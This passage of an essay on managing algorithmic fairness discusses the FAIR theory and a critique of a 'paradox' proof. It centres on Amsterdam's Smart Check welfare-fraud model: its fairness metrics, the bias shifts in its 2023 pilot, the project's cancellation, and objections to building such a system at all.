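A documented compromise can become outdated. Jing Tian, an information systems researcher at Penn State, argues in *Q&A* (Livingston, 2026) that organisations should manage fairness continuously, as they do cybersecurity. With two colleagues, Tian developed a theory called FAIR (fairness adaptation through AI-augmented responsiveness). According to the theory, conflicts persist because people have different ideas of fairness, fairness competes with goals such as profit, and what is fair to an individual may not be fair to a group.

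In Tian's example, an AI system decides which emergency patients to treat first. A doctor wants the same criteria for everyone, a patient advocate wants priority for underserved communities, and an administrator wants to treat as many people as possible. FAIR divides such a system into its data, its model and the rules that turn predictions into decisions. AI agents monitor all three, report new disparities and test possible changes. People decide which disparities matter and which changes to approve. A central team sets minimum standards for the whole organisation, with more human oversight where the stakes are higher.

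Jafari, Ozcinar and Anbarjafari (2026), in *Responsible AI*, argue that treating these conflicts as trade-offs makes them worse. They call the conflict between the value and the risks of AI a paradox, meaning a contradiction that persists over time. They argue that an organisation that optimises a weighted sum of the two always responds late to changing conditions, and they present a proof that the tension must therefore keep growing.

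The proof is unconvincing. It relies on an equation in which tension can never fall, and Jafari and colleagues do not derive that equation from their own definition of tension. Tension also stops growing if the organisation responds without delay, which suggests that the problem is the slow response. An organisation that accepted the paradox but reacted just as slowly would have the same problem. Their definition of a paradox also fits ordinary trade-offs, including the lender's choice between profit and equal approval rates, where no policy is best on both.

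Running the optimiser each month with the same formula and new data can correct for a change in base rates, but it cannot reveal that the formula omits a group or that people no longer accept the weights. FAIR makes someone responsible for noticing these problems and changing the objective. A defender of the one-formula reading could accept all of this and describe it as re-optimising with a revised formula. FAIR's contribution is therefore mainly organisational, though it counts against the idea that people can settle the balance once and leave the optimiser alone.

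Jafari and colleagues also suggest practical strategies, such as emphasising different values at different times or in different parts of an organisation. Varying the emphasis between parts of an organisation fits the survey's finding that people weigh fairness against privacy differently for jobs than for mortgages.

### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam followed much of this advice when it built Smart Check, a model that selected welfare applications for investigation, which caseworkers had done before. An investigation can involve bank statements, interviews and home visits, and more than half find nothing wrong. The city wanted fewer investigations, a higher success rate and less bias.

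The model gave each application a risk score based on 15 data points, such as assets and previous benefits, and left out sex, nationality and age. According to *Researchworthiness*, the system's official public entry in the Algorithm Register, employees would check every flagged application and make the final decision.

Amsterdam defined fairness as an equal "false positive share", the proportion of all applicants in a group who are wrongly flagged. It reasoned that this would spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, an investigation based on the city's code and test results, compares this definition with other criteria for the original model.

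| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, out of all applicants | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of all applicants (the city's criterion) | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of those who did not need investigating | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of all those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The first three measures suggest bias against non-Dutch applicants, but the last suggests bias against Dutch ones. The city's criterion also differs from an equal false-positive rate. The figures imply that 53% of Dutch applicants and 40% of non-Dutch applicants did not need investigating. If the city had wrongly flagged 15% of all applicants in each group, it would have met its criterion exactly. But among applicants who did not need investigating, it would have flagged 28% of the Dutch and 37% of the non-Dutch.

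When the city tested the model on recent applications, people with non-Western nationalities were almost twice as likely to be wrongly flagged as people with Western ones. Caseworkers had a different bias, against women and Dutch nationals. The city corrected the model by reweighting its training data, much as Kamiran and Calders had proposed. Among applicants who had needed investigating, it gave less weight to those with non-Western nationalities and more to those with Western ones, and it did the reverse among applicants who had not needed investigating.

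The two groups' false positive shares became almost equal. But the gap between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants on the last measure grew, as did the disadvantage for full-time parents, a group the city had not checked. Lighthouse Reports concludes that reducing one kind of bias always increases another. The impossibility theorems prove less than this, because a more accurate model can narrow several gaps at once, although this correction did not.

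The city then used the model on nearly 1,600 real applications in 2023. Lighthouse Reports found that it flagged more people than intended and was hardly better than caseworkers at finding applications that needed investigating. The bias had also reversed, so that women were 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch applicants were more likely to be wrongly flagged than non-Dutch ones.

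The city's research platform, openresearch.amsterdam, gives a more favourable account. It reports that the model appeared to perform better than the old method, with fewer false positives, and that the analysis of bias was inconclusive. The two accounts conflict on performance, but they may be compatible on bias because the pilot was small. Suppose the model wrongly flagged 15% of 800 men and 18.3% of 800 women, a relative difference of 22%. If the model treated both sexes alike, a gap at least that large would still occur by chance about 8% of the time.

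In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official responsible for social affairs, stopped the project because the city could not be certain of preventing discrimination. The city council agreed the following April. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) puts the cost at roughly €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consulting firm Deloitte.

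The city's choices before the pilot would probably have counted as fair enough, since it had compared several criteria and explained its decision. The pilot showed that choosing a target carefully does not guarantee that the model will meet it. Monitoring, which FAIR would recommend, revealed the problem, but the city still had to decide whether to fix the model or abandon it. The project's manager wanted about 12 more months of testing.

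### Whether to build the system at all

Critics object that compromise procedures can make a system look legitimate when nobody should build it. Amsterdam consulted its Participation Council, a group of benefit recipients and their representatives, which advised the city in March 2022 to stop the project. The council thought that processing so much personal data was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. Although the council had objected to the whole project, the city responded by removing some variables, including age, and continued.

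Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, said in the article on the Pulitzer Center's site that the city had used every tool of responsible AI on "something that is fundamentally a bad idea". He doubted that it could ever check enough combinations of traits, such as migrant women in particular postcodes. He suggested an algorithm to find people who were entitled to benefits but had not applied.

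Safeguards may do little to change such objections. The Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged?* describes research in which a right of appeal only slightly increased benefit recipients' trust in AI and did not overcome their basic opposition. Hilde Weerts, who studies algorithmic fairness, argues in Cursor's *Fairness methods alone won’t fix algorithmic discrimination* that preventing discrimination means addressing its deeper causes instead of adding optimisation afterwards.

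The main reply is that whatever procedure is used instead of a rejected algorithm may be no fairer. Amsterdam went back to caseworkers, whose decisions the city's own analysis had found to be biased against women and Dutch nationals. Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, thought that stopping had let the city avoid this problem. Bambauer and Zarsky similarly want critics to compare an AI system with the human decisions it would replace.

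A second reply is that a good procedure can include the option of not building anything. Before they consider trade-offs, Bambauer and Zarsky ask whether an organisation needs to distinguish between people at all, or could use a lottery, a queue or equal treatment instead. The third condition of principlism also requires developers to consider alternatives. In the survey by Bosri and colleagues, participants found human decisions significantly more acceptable than automated ones for prison sentences, hiring and mortgages. A survey that offers only automated systems may therefore leave out the option many people want.

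These replies show that a compromise procedure need not favour building a system, but Amsterdam's procedure mostly did. The city stopped because of the pilot's results, but the Participation Council's privacy objection would have been just as strong if the false positive shares had stayed equal. Elected councillors learned of the project only in the month the pilot was due to start, after years of development. If the city had first asked them whether it should profile applicants, they could have considered the objection before it spent the money.
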